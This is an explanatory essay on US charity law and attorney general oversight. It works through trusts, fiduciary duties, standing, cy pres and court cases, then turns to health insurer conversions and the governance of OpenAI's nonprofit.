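# Charity law and attorney general oversight of AI nonprofits

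## How charity law protects a public purpose

American charity law, most of which is state law, governs property and organisations devoted to a public purpose, such as relieving poverty or paying for medical research. Each state's attorney general, its chief law officer, enforces this law on the public's behalf. For most of its history, charity law concerned hospitals, colleges, churches and family foundations. It now matters to artificial intelligence too, because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grew out of a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity, and a nonprofit still controls the company.

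A promise like that is hard to enforce because a charity has no shareholders. If the directors of an ordinary company spend its money on themselves, the shareholders lose money and can sue. A charity exists to help the public, or some large and changing part of it, but those people don't own the charity. Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations* (2026), a set of teaching materials, says that companies answer to boards and shareholders, while the attorney general is often the only body with responsibility over a charity.

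The problem of who can enforce a charitable purpose is centuries old. An ordinary private trust, in which one person holds property for another, was generally valid only if it had beneficiaries who could enforce the trustee's duties. A charitable trust served a broad purpose and usually had no such beneficiaries. English courts therefore let the attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, go to court for the public under the king's role as *parens patriae*, protector of those who could not protect themselves. American states inherited this arrangement. This history comes from a draft, excerpted in The ALI Adviser, by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that writes summaries of the law for courts to consult.

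### Trusts, corporations and gifts

Suppose Helen Marsh wants to give a building and $1 million to create a free library in her town.

Marsh could give both to a local bank with written instructions to use them for a free public library. That would create a charitable trust, in which someone must use property for a charitable purpose that benefits the public rather than named individuals. A charitable trust requires a donor, property, and a charitable purpose. As trustee, the bank holds title to the building, but it may not turn the reading room into a branch office. If Marsh had told the bank to buy books for her three nephews instead, she would have created a private trust, which the nephews could have enforced themselves.

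Or she and her neighbours could set up a nonprofit corporation, which has no owners and may not distribute its income or assets for private gain. They would file a certificate of incorporation with the state (California calls it the articles of incorporation) setting out the purpose, "to operate a free public library", and a board of directors would run the corporation. Most large American charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, take this form. Directors usually have more freedom than trustees. They can move the library to a better building and can often amend the certificate itself. California courts have more than once had to decide the harder question of what then happens to money people gave under the old wording.

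The American Law Institute's draft applies the attorney general's authority to every charity, whatever its legal form. But regulation of charitable trusts and corporations varies somewhat from state to state, both on paper and in practice, as the law professor Evelyn Brody wrote in the *Indiana Law Journal*.

Suppose two neighbours each give the library $50,000. One writes on the cheque that the money is for children's books. This is a restricted gift, and the directors may not spend it on a new roof. The other attaches no instructions, so the gift is for general purposes. The directors may spend it on the roof, wages or children's books, but not on a swimming pool for the town, because the library's stated purpose limits everything it holds. Attorneys general can protect both kinds of gift. NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), a handbook from the National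 Association of Attorneys General, includes among charitable assets even public donations that a charity holds as general funds.

The difference between the two cheques matters in a dispute. The donor who paid for children's books can point to a specific instruction and sum. Anyone complaining about the other $50,000 has to show that the directors acted entirely outside the library's purpose, which is harder when that purpose is broad.

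### What the directors owe

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and loyalty for the purpose they serve. Care requires the library's directors to read the accounts, ask questions and take advice before they invest Marsh's $1 million. If a director owns the shop next door and wants to rent it to the library as a storeroom, loyalty requires that director to disclose the interest and leave the decision to the others. OpenAI's nonprofit board has the same duty. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the board owes its duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law.

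Fiduciary duty leaves much room for bad decisions. A library board that buys too many detective novels, or opens on the wrong days, has probably breached nothing. Under the American Law Institute's draft, an attorney general's power to regulate a charity does not include a power to replace the directors' judgment on matters within their discretion. The boundary of that discretion is fairly easy to find for a library, but much less clear for a charity whose purpose is to make a technology benefit humanity. Directors who disagree completely about how fast to build the technology can each sincerely say that they are pursuing the mission.

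The ban on private gain is more clear-cut. The library may pay its librarian a reasonable salary, earn a surplus from its café, and even own shares in a business. But its directors may not divide the surplus among themselves, or share out what remains of the $1 million if the library closes.

The founding certificate of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity that the industrialist Howard Hughes founded in Delaware in 1953, put this into effect. It barred the institute from paying dividends, earnings, profits or assets to its trustee or, with some exceptions, to any private individual. If the institute dissolved, whatever remained after debts had to go to organisations devoted exclusively to the same purposes. Federal tax law encourages charities to adopt such terms. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for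 corporate and trust disputes, explained that the institute could not have obtained its income tax exemption if its earnings or leftover assets could pass to private hands.

### Who may sue

Suppose next that the library's directors let the collection rot and lease the reading room to a friend's nightclub for a dollar a year. This is plainly a breach, but a lawsuit also needs a plaintiff with standing, the legal right to bring that claim in court, and one may be hard to find. A regular reader has lost a place to read, but so has everyone else in town, and she cannot show that the library owed her anything in particular. Marsh has died, and her son would struggle to base a claim on money that she gave away.

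*Wier* involved a larger version of the son's problem. Hughes had made himself the institute's sole trustee, with full power to run it, and he died in April 1976 without naming a successor. An executive committee took charge, and two of its members largely controlled it. In July 1978 the committee purported to amend the certificate to abolish the office of trustee and keep the powers for itself. Delaware's attorney general sued over who should run the institute, and William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in Delaware, sued alongside him. The institute conceded the attorney general's authority but asked the court to dismiss Lummis.

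Lummis argued that he had inherited the office of trustee, or at least had a duty to see that the court filled it. He also relied on an old common-law right of "visitation", under which a founder's heirs could inspect a charity and correct its course. The court rejected all of these arguments. A power to run a charity is not property and does not pass to an estate. A donor who has given up all interest in a fund has no standing to sue over its later use, and neither do people who claim through him. On visitation, the court adopted a leading treatise's view that heirs are often numerous and hard to find, and may be openly hostile to an institution that took the family's money.

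That left the attorney general, who in the court's view has the exclusive power to sue to enforce charitable trusts. The beneficiaries of a charity are a large and shifting group, few of whom could prove that they in particular would receive anything, and if any of them could sue, trustees would face "unreasonable and vexatious litigation". But if the attorney general lacks the staff or the will to sue, the nightclub stays, and the readers cannot sue to remove it. Not every state follows the rule Delaware applied in 1979. California lets a few other people sue, including a charity's own directors. Lummis's lawyers cited decisions from Pennsylvania, New York and elsewhere in support of a founder's right to be heard, but the court found them inapplicable to a charitable corporation in which Hughes had kept no financial interest.

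The attorney general's role also limits what private parties can settle between themselves. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), a corporation that administered a charitable trust had agreed to sell some of the trust's land, and the Delaware Supreme Court was asked whether the corporation had the power to do so. The only parties were the corporation and the buyers. The court noticed on its own that both sides probably wanted the same answer, so neither had a reason to argue for the public. It refused to decide the question until the attorney general had joined the case and had a chance to be heard. It cited a New Hampshire case in which two religious societies had each claimed the rents from land left to support the ministry and then settled, and the court there held the settlement invalid.

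### When the purpose fails

Sometimes a charitable purpose becomes impossible through no one's fault. Suppose the state builds a dam that floods the valley, and Marsh's town ceases to exist. The money is still charitable, so the directors cannot keep it, and Marsh's son usually cannot reclaim it. Under cy pres (from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible"), a court may redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original one can no longer be carried out. A judge might send the $1 million to the library in the next town, where most of the residents now live. Many courts also ask whether the donor wanted to support this kind of cause generally, or cared only about the one library and would have preferred the gift to lapse.

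Cy pres applies only in narrow circumstances. A library charity's board does not qualify because it has lost interest in books or because the building would be worth more as flats. A court makes the decision, and the attorney general represents the public in the case, which gives some protection against directors who find the charity's original purpose inconvenient.

### What an attorney general can do

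The work covers more than lawsuits. NAAG's handbook lists five main areas: nonprofit corporations, charitable trusts, fundraising from the public, registration, and healthcare conversions. NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101* describes a conversion as the sale of all or a substantial part of a charity's assets, typically a hospital's, to a for-profit buyer. Some states have a statute for such sales. In other states, the attorney general relies on the general power to protect charities.

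California's main charity oversight statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. Under section 12581, it covers charitable corporations, trustees and other legal entities that hold property for charitable purposes, along with professional fundraisers. Section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. It also lists other laws the attorney general can use to do so, including the nonprofit corporation statutes, parts of the Probate Code, consumer-protection law and a few sections of the Penal Code. The memorandum with OpenAI records that the Act also applies to nonprofits incorporated in other states that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's.

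If Marsh's library were in California, the nightclub affair would probably come to light through paperwork. Charities there must register with the attorney general and file annual reports, and a sudden drop in rent might catch an auditor's eye, or a reader might complain. Section 12588 lets the attorney general investigate a charity's transactions and relationships. A slide presentation by the California Attorney General sets out the steps that can follow:

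- informal contact or an audit letter
- a subpoena, which compels the library to hand over the lease and the board's minutes
- a letter requiring corrective action, or a written assurance that the library will comply
- administrative action, such as suspending or revoking its registration
- a civil lawsuit or criminal charges

The attorney general can sue for an injunction, a court order that stops the lease. The court can also make the directors repay what the library lost, remove them from the board and, in a serious enough case, dissolve the corporation and transfer its assets to another charity. For some complaints, the attorney general may first send the corporation notice under section 6216 of the California Corporations Code, and may sue if it does not give a satisfactory answer within 30 days.

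Under section 12598, the attorney general can recover legal fees and the cost of auditors and experts from the defendants, though a court may award a charity its costs if the suit was frivolous or in bad faith. Section 12591.1 sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for violating the Act with intent to deceive or defraud, which is a small sum for a technology company.

Advance notice may be more useful than any penalty, because a court can stop a sale much more easily than it can unwind one. California charities must generally notify the attorney general before they dispose of substantially all their assets. An attorney general can also obtain notice by agreement, as when OpenAI's nonprofit promised California at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the company beneath it. Under the American Law Institute's draft, the attorney general must also receive notice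 of every judicial proceeding that implicates the protection of charitable assets, and has the right to intervene.

Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, has a less elaborate system than California. Its attorney general's power over charities comes mainly from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, as *Gordy* and *Wier* illustrate. A single general clause in the Delaware Code, section 2504(1) of title 29, preserves the powers that the constitution, statutes and common law gave the attorney general before 1969. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no rule establishing a charity registration office there. So Delaware's attorney general can take a charity that departs from its purpose to court, much as California's can, but has fewer routine filings that might reveal the departure.

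Both offices work under the same limits. An attorney general is not a trustee of the state's charities, and must ask a court to appoint new directors or order a change of policy. The government does not own charitable assets. Brody adds that the public a charity serves is often a group chosen by its founders, funders and board, rather than the general public. In practice, much happens without a judge. According to the American Law Institute's draft, attorneys general increasingly use informal measures to shape how charities govern themselves. A charity facing a long investigation also has good reason to bargain.

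Everyday charity cases are modest in scale. In March 2026 California's attorney general sued six people and three organisations over alleged sham charities. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Files Lawsuit Against Individuals and Charities* (2026), the complaint alleges that the defendants pretended to run youth softball leagues, gained access to fundraising programmes at the San Diego Padres' baseball stadium, and spent about $3.8 million on themselves. The alleged scheme ran from 2014 to 2023, despite California's detailed charity statute.

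### Public benefit corporations

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. It has shareholders and can pay them dividends, but its directors must balance the shareholders' interests with the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. It is not a charity, so the ban on private gain does not apply to it.

The term "public benefit corporation" causes confusion because California also uses it for a kind of charity, the nonprofit public benefit corporation. The memorandum between California and OpenAI uses both meanings in neighbouring paragraphs. One describes OpenAI's new for-profit PBC, and the next refers to the attorney general's duty to protect assets held by "public benefit corporations", meaning charities. In discussions of OpenAI, "PBC" almost always refers to the Delaware company.

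### Why AI raises the question

The sums at stake in AI are far larger than the ones this law usually handles. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in interests in the company, made up of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is over 40,000 times the money in the softball case, and it makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A special class of share would let the foundation control the company's board even if it sold its 26% stake, according to the campaigner Catherine Bracy in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate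 switch from nonprofit status* (2026). The foundation's directors therefore have a say over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and over whether it releases AI systems that could affect people everywhere, including people who never use them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries whom the state's attorney general represents in OpenAI's case.

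## When a stated mission binds: three court decisions

A charity's purpose clause is often only a sentence or two long, and directors may find it inconvenient decades later. In two California cases, from 1964 and 1977, judges held directors closely to the clause, even though their alternative plans were also charitable. In 1991 the Delaware Supreme Court gave far more freedom to the directors of a family foundation whose purpose covered almost any kind of charity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates mainly in California, so both approaches matter to it.

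### A college changes the medicine it teaches

The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths in California since 1914. Osteopaths had the same legal rights to practise as other physicians, but their training emphasised the muscles and skeleton and treatment by manipulating the body. In 1961 the college's board agreed to carry out its part of a deal between the state's medical and osteopathic associations. The college would drop "osteopathic" from its name, seek approval as a conventional medical school, and help end the distinction between the two professions. The board renamed it the California College of Medicine.

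Three of the college's trustees sued the other 23 to stop the change, alleging that the college held more than $1.5 million in trust for charitable purposes. The plaintiffs in *Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons v. California Medical Ass'n* (1964), a companion lawsuit over the same merger, put the college's property at more than $5 million. The trial court dismissed the trustees' case on a demurrer, which is a defendant's argument that the plaintiffs would lose even if every fact they alleged were true.

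The California Supreme Court revived the case. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Traynor began with the articles of incorporation, which gave the purpose as running "an osteopathic medical and surgical college" that would teach all branches of learning to do with "health maintenance". The majority of the trustees argued that the second half of that sentence let the college teach anything about health, including conventional medicine. Traynor read the second half in light of the first. The college could teach conventional medicine, as it already did according to the complaint, but only as far as this helped to train osteopaths. The complaint also alleged that the college had presented itself to the public as osteopathic for decades and raised money on that basis.

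California's attorney general, Stanley Mosk, had declined to act. His office had reviewed the plan and concluded that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest". Traynor called this test "clearly incorrect". A charity can use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, so money for training osteopaths had to be used for that, even if a conventional medical school would serve the public just as well.

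Because the case had not yet gone to trial, Traynor had to assume that the complaint was true. He left it to the trial court to decide whether the new curriculum would differ much from the old one. He also did not consider whether a court might have allowed the change under cy pres, since nobody had raised it. *Holt* therefore settled what the three trustees had to prove, but not whether the college had abandoned its purpose.

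### Who may sue in California

Mosk had not given the three trustees permission to sue, and he argued that only he could enforce the college's purpose. Traynor disagreed and adopted the rule that a trustee, or another person with "a sufficient special interest", may also bring a case. He saw little risk of harassing lawsuits from trustees, who are few and whose job is to manage the charity. They are also likely to notice wrongdoing before an attorney general does. The attorney general must still be a party to any such case, to represent the public.

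Justice McComb dissented. The statutes told the attorney general to act and mentioned nobody else, and a 1954 decision had read them in the same way. If the rule was a bad one, he argued, the Legislature could change it. In 1978 the Legislature did change it, in the direction Traynor had taken. Under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, the following may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

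- the charity itself, or one of its members suing in its name
- an officer of the charity
- a director of the charity
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, such as someone entitled to take back a building if the charity stops using it as a library
- the attorney general, or a "relator", meaning a person whom the attorney general authorises to sue

The attorney general must receive notice of a case that anyone else on this list brings, and may join it.

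Winning such a case does not always undo the deal. Under the California Code, a court may cancel or block a contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the case and the result would be fair. The court also may not cancel or block the contract if someone paid under it in good faith, without actual notice of the trust restriction. An investor who did not know about a charity's restrictions could therefore keep what it had bought.

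In California, a charity director who sues her fellow directors can continue the case even if they vote her off the board. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued her four colleagues in May 2017 over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November the four re-elected one another but not her. Two lower courts held that she had lost her right to continue the suit, but the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Chief Justice Guerrero reasoned that the lower courts' rule would let directors accused of wrongdoing shut down the case against them. The attorney general no longer claimed that only his office could police charities, and told the court that he could not do it by himself. California had more than 110,000 registered charities at the time, with over $850 billion in assets.

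Caring about a charity does not by itself give someone the special interest that confers standing to sue. In the California Court of Appeal's *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services, Inc.* (2022), a group calling itself the Autonomous Region accused the trustee that holds Narcotics Anonymous's intellectual property of breaching its duty. The court held that the group had no standing. Whether a donor has standing became one of the main disputes in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

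### A hospital that wanted to run clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital had operated in Los Angeles since 1927 with the help of a Catholic order, the Franciscan Sisters of the Sacred Heart. In 1971, with the hospital in financial difficulty, its board leased the building to a hospital company for 25 years. The rent would be at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million after two years. The board planned to spend much of it on free clinics for poor people in East and South Central Los Angeles. The hospital and the Sisters asked a court to confirm that the plan was lawful, and the attorney general, Evelle Younger, opposed them. The trial judge approved the lease.

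In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), Presiding Justice Kaus ruled against the hospital on appeal. The hospital's articles of incorporation listed several purposes, including running a hospital, educating nurses and medical students, and performing "acts of Christian charity particularly among the sick and ailing". The hospital argued that free clinics were an act of Christian charity, and it also relied on a catch-all clause that let it do anything useful to carry out its purposes.

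Kaus agreed that the corporation could run clinics, and it had run one for years. But he thought all its purposes assumed a working hospital. The corporation's name included the word "hospital", and its articles never mentioned clinics. The articles also directed the hospital's revenue towards improving the hospital and expanding its other charitable work, which made sense only if the hospital continued. Kaus read the catch-all clause in light of the specific purposes before it, so it added little.

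The corporation's conduct supported the same conclusion. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, told the state tax authority that it was in the "business of running a hospital", and asked the public to give money for one.

Kaus was willing to assume that the clinics were a good use of charitable funds, but as in *Holt*, that did not matter. The corporation could add clinics to its hospital, but it could not give up the hospital and keep the assets. If it gave up the hospital, its articles directed the assets to three other hospitals, in order, and then to the Archbishop of Los Angeles. California courts had taken property away from a charity before. In *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* (1953), the trial court had found that the society repudiated its charitable trust, and had appointed a historical society to replace it as trustee of all the property. Traynor dealt with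 the Pioneer Society's appeal.

The hospital case depended on a rule from an earlier California decision. A corporation that exists only for charity holds all its assets in trust for the purposes in its articles, even if the donors gave no instructions. That rule protects the $50,000 that a neighbour gave Helen Marsh's library without instructions.

In the same case, the Sisters had claimed $16 million for their past work, although the hospital had already paid every amount they had asked for. The board settled by promising $200 a month to each member of the order over 70, whether or not she had ever worked at Queen of Angels. The order had 129 such Sisters, so this would have cost $309,600 in the first year. Kaus agreed with the trial judge, who had found the claim honest but baseless and held that the settlement was not a proper exercise of business judgment.

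Kaus gave the board more discretion over the fees for arranging the lease, an ordinary business matter, than over whether to keep running a hospital. Part of the fees would go to John Brandlin, who was the hospital's lawyer and one of its directors, and who had once planned to start his own hospital company. Kaus called this combination "legal and professional dynamite". But Brandlin appeared to have followed the rules on disclosing his interest and stepping aside, and the trial judge had accepted the fees, so Kaus let them stand.

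### A family foundation in Delaware

Fred M. Kirby set up the F.M. Kirby Foundation in Delaware in 1931. Its certificate required it to operate "exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes", a description that almost any charitable grant would fit. In the 1980s, Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, and three of the founder's grandchildren went to court. They accused the fourth grandchild, Fred Kirby II, of using the foundation for his own ends, not of supporting the wrong causes.

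Fred ran the foundation and chaired Alleghany Corporation, whose shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law required the foundation to get rid of most of those shares by 1986 or pay an extra tax. In 1985 the foundation exchanged about 1.1 million of them, worth roughly $86 million, for shares in American Express that Alleghany owned. Fred and his three siblings were then the foundation's only directors, and all four held large amounts of Alleghany stock, so they stood to gain if the foundation accepted too little for its shares. Oberly challenged the exchange on the foundation's behalf.

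He wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost forbids trustees from doing business with their own trust. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Justice Walsh (1991) refused. The founder could have created a trust but chose a corporation, and Walsh thought the law should respect that choice. Corporate law permits directors to make a deal in which they have a personal interest if it is fair. Because the foundation had no independent director to approve the exchange, the four siblings had to meet the demanding "entire fairness" test by proving both that they bargained properly and that the price was fair.

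Walsh found that they had met it. The foundation's lawyer had negotiated for weeks with Alleghany's bankers. He demanded more than the market price, they offered less, and they settled on the market price. Any other buyer would probably have insisted on a discount. Oberly objected that the exchange saved Alleghany $26 million in tax and that the foundation should have received a share. Walsh replied that the foundation could not have obtained the tax saving from anyone else, so any price better than its next best offer was fair.

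The siblings' own complaint was about control. The foundation's members elected its directors, and the certificate required at least three members. Fred had been the only member for eleven years when, in 1984, he secretly appointed his wife and four children. After his siblings found out, they passed a bylaw to replace his family with themselves. Fred and his family then voted them off the board. Walsh held that Fred had violated the certificate by waiting so long to appoint new members, but that the appointments had made the complaint moot. Walsh found that Fred's other actions were within his powers. A court, Walsh wrote, "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by the people who run a charity, any more than it can with a business. It may have helped Fred that the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million while he ran it.

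This deference had limits. In Walsh's view, those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, or endangers the assets, is beyond the corporation's powers, and approval by independent directors would not make it binding. The courts can also remove a director who betrays the charity. But Walsh found no such threat in the Kirbys' case, so his opinion gives little guidance on what would count as one.

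### Trust law and corporate law

In California, the stated purpose attaches to the charity's assets. If Marsh's library changed its articles to become a theatre, the directors would still have to use the money it already had for a library, or ask a court to release it. In Delaware, a donor makes an outright gift to the corporation for its corporate purposes, and the certificate and bylaws define the directors' duties. Walsh took this rule from the Delaware courts' decisions in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*. In the first of those decisions, Vice Chancellor Short explained that members of a foundation had challenged a grant of 55% of its assets to another charity.

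This difference is smaller than it can look, because Delaware strictly enforces a certificate whose terms are clear. Walsh struck down the siblings' bylaw because the certificate gave members, not directors, the power to choose new members. If the certificate had committed the foundation to running a hospital, the same reasoning should have stopped the directors from closing it. Walsh also doubted that trust law would have changed the result of the share exchange, since trustees could have asked a court to approve the exchange as fair.

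The two approaches differ more if a board changes its certificate first and its activities afterwards. A Delaware board that did so could argue that its gifts now served the new purpose, but *Holt* makes that argument very hard to win in California. Nobody in the Kirby case had tried to change the foundation's purpose, so Walsh did not have to decide whether the argument would work in Delaware.

The states also assign enforcement differently. Oberly warned that the public would have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official" if Delaware allowed deals like the Alleghany exchange. Traynor had cited a similar worry as a reason to let trustees sue. Walsh answered that Delaware law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement, and that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal effectively approves it for the beneficiaries. Delaware still lets some others go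 to court. Howard Hughes's estate could not sue over his medical institute, but Walsh accepted that the ousted Kirby siblings, as former directors, could ask a court to review Fred's conduct.

### A Delaware charity in California

Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about how a corporation governs itself. OpenAI relied on this doctrine in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that Musk could not sue under section 5142 because the section did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit.

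Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in *Musk v. Altman* in January 2026. The doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the dispute. She held that section 5142 applied because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had its main office there, and because Musk alleged that it had breached its duties there.

Her ruling is one footnote in a pretrial order and does not bind other courts. It covers only who may sue, and does not settle which state's law decides whether the directors behaved properly. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California uses Delaware law for the board's duties and California's statute for the state's supervision.

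One dispute could therefore involve both states' laws. Suppose Marsh had incorporated her library in Delaware but built it in Sacramento, and the board rented a storeroom from one of its directors. A California court might let another director sue under section 5142 and then use Delaware's test to decide whether the rent was fair.

### How much a broad purpose permits

One objection is that a broad enough purpose clause lets directors do almost anything, so *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* restrain only charities whose lawyers failed to write one. The Kirby Foundation supports this objection. If its directors had moved all their grants from hospitals to opera, nobody could have used the certificate to stop them. The ban on private gain and the duty to protect the assets would still have applied, but neither restricts which causes directors support.

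The California directors also had broad language, but it did not protect them. "All branches of learning" and "acts of Christian charity" each appeared alongside a specific activity, which the judges treated as the main purpose. To give directors the freedom the Kirbys had, a founder has to leave the specific activity out. A rich family using its own money can do that easily, but it is harder for an organisation that needs to persuade donors and recruits to support a particular project.

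A charity's public statements can also narrow a broad clause, as they did for Queen of Angels, but less reliably. Brody (2004) describes a federal appeals court decision, under North Carolina law, about the March of Dimes, a national polio charity's annual fundraising campaign. The court held that the campaign's publicity did not restrict how the charity used the donations, at least while polio patients in the county concerned were still receiving proper care.

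Even a narrow purpose leaves directors many choices. Queen of Angels could have opened clinics, cut wards or borrowed money, and a court probably wouldn't have intervened as long as the hospital kept running. OpenAI's founding purpose also named a specific activity, supporting AI research and development, alongside the general aim of benefiting the public. A court could hold directors to the activity more easily than to the aim.

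## Nonprofit health insurers that became companies

The court would not let Queen of Angels close its hospital and keep the assets. In the 1980s and 1990s, many American health insurers wanted to go further and stop being charities. Regulators gradually settled on allowing an insurer to become an ordinary company if its full value went to another charity.

Conversions of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers provide the most experience with charities becoming companies. Over about 30 years, 166 nonprofit hospitals and insurers merged with for-profit companies or became for-profit themselves, according to the New York news site City Limits. A 2001 survey it cited found that the deals had created 139 foundations with a combined $15.3 billion.

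The biggest insurers to convert were Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, which doctors and hospitals founded in the 1930s under state charitable charters. The early plans insured anyone who applied, healthy or not, and charged everyone in an area the same premium. In return, states gave them tax breaks. Commercial insurers later competed for the healthiest customers, and the Blue Cross plans eventually did too, as the magazine Governing reported in *Stinging the Blues*.

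### Health Net's managers make an offer

Health Net was a large Californian health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that mostly pays for care from its own network of doctors and hospitals. It had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, and its managers wanted to be able to raise money from investors. Under their first plan, 32 managers would take control of the company and a new charity would receive $108 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* reported that Health Net had just earned $42.6 million in a year, so the charity would have received about two and a half years' profit.

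The managers raised the charity's share to $127 million and proposed to buy the HMO itself for $1.5 million, while outsiders were offering up to $300 million. The managers also dominated the board that had to judge the rival bids. "This is stealing the public's money," Harry Snyder of Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan*. Blue Cross of California was one of the outside bidders that complained about the managers' conflict of interest.

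In February 1992 the state's corporations commissioner, Thomas Sayles, announced better terms. Health Net would pay a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, $75 million at once and another $225 million plus interest later, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The foundation also received 80% of the company's stock, according to a company history, *WellPoint Health Networks Inc.* Leaders of the foundation later wrote for Grantmakers in Health, an association of health funders, that the deal was worth about $350 million at first and, after further mergers, eventually more than $1 billion.

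The managers' $127 million offer was therefore less than half of what outsiders would pay at the time, and about an eighth of what the charity eventually got. Nobody in 1992 could have known the later figure. Taking shares instead of only cash lets a charity gain if the company's value later rises, but also exposes it to a loss if the value falls.

Nevada did much worse. Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, and Nevada's regulators failed to value their state's plan before its assets left the state. Governing reported that Nevada got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. In Georgia, the legislature passed a law in 1995 that let the state's Blue Cross plan convert without paying a charity, according to The American Prospect. Obtaining an $80 million foundation took three years and a lawsuit, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*.

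### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California nearly went bankrupt in the late 1980s. Its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, cut its staff from 6,500 to 3,825, and by 1991 its yearly profit was $159.7 million. In 1992 he moved its most profitable businesses into a subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. Early the next year Blue Cross sold about 20% of WellPoint to investors for $517 million, keeping the other 80% and nearly all the votes. Because Blue Cross itself remained a nonprofit, the state's Department of Corporations approved the sale without requiring any payment to charity.

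Consumers Union and the California Medical Association thought Blue Cross had found a loophole. State assemblyman Phillip Isenberg sponsored a bill to make the insurer pay. In August 1993 Blue Cross headed off the bill by agreeing to give $5 million a year to health programmes for 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993). Each payment would have been about 3% of Blue Cross's 1991 profit.

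Gary Mendoza became corporations commissioner that month, and in December he told Blue Cross that the agreement was not enough. In April 1994 he asked for at least $100 million that year and 40% of its WellPoint shares. Blue Cross offered $125 million and 12 million shares, and argued that no statute entitled the state to the stock. The Los Angeles Times (1994) calculated that Blue Cross's whole stake in WellPoint was then worth $2.4 billion.

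The Blue Cross name had been another obstacle. Until May 1994 the plans' national association did not let a for-profit company be the main holder of a Blue Cross licence, so Blue Cross of California would have lost its brand if it had fully converted. After the association changed the rule, Blue Cross proposed to convert completely and give all its remaining assets to two new foundations. It planned to merge WellPoint with another insurer at the same time, but the merger collapsed. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Health Giants' Deal Off* that Mendoza said Blue Cross still had to compensate the public.

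Under the final plan, the whole 80% stake went to charity. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) put the two foundations' combined endowment at about $3 billion. *Governing* later gave the figure as $3.2 billion, or 32 times the $100 million that Blue Cross had first agreed to pay. This included $800 million in cash, because WellPoint paid its shareholders $10 a share and Blue Cross held 80 million shares. Blue Cross merged into WellPoint on 20 May 1996, and the two foundations became the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Within a few years they had endowments of more than $4 billion and had given away over $600 million.

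WellPoint's share price tripled in the years after the conversion, and in 2004 the company merged with another insurer, Anthem, in a deal worth $18.4 billion, according to KFF Health News' *California Insurance Commissioner Approves Anthem-WellPoint Merger*. WellPoint had bought several other insurers by then, so that figure does not show that California sold too cheaply.

Charity law alone did not produce this result. Mendoza's department had approved the share sale before he arrived, and legislators had accepted the $100 million. *Governing* attributed much of his success to WellPoint's political mistakes, such as annoying Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance scheme he was promoting.

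### Value, payment and independence

Consumers Union developed a method from its experience of these disputes, and Consumer Reports' *Issues Raised When a Nonprofit Proposes to Convert* (2013) describes it. The regulator commissions an independent valuation of the charity. If the regulator approves the conversion, the full value goes to a foundation with a similar purpose. Neither the old nonprofit nor the new company may have any influence over that foundation.

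Valuation is difficult because the price of a single share can understate what a whole company is worth. Someone who buys all of an insurer's shares, unlike someone who buys a few, can replace the managers, close unprofitable lines or merge the insurer with another. Buyers usually pay extra for this power, which is called a control premium. Suppose a charity owns all 10 million shares of an insurer, and the share prices of similar insurers imply a value of $100 each. The shares would be worth $1 billion without a control premium. With a premium of 25%, the charity should receive $1.25 billion.

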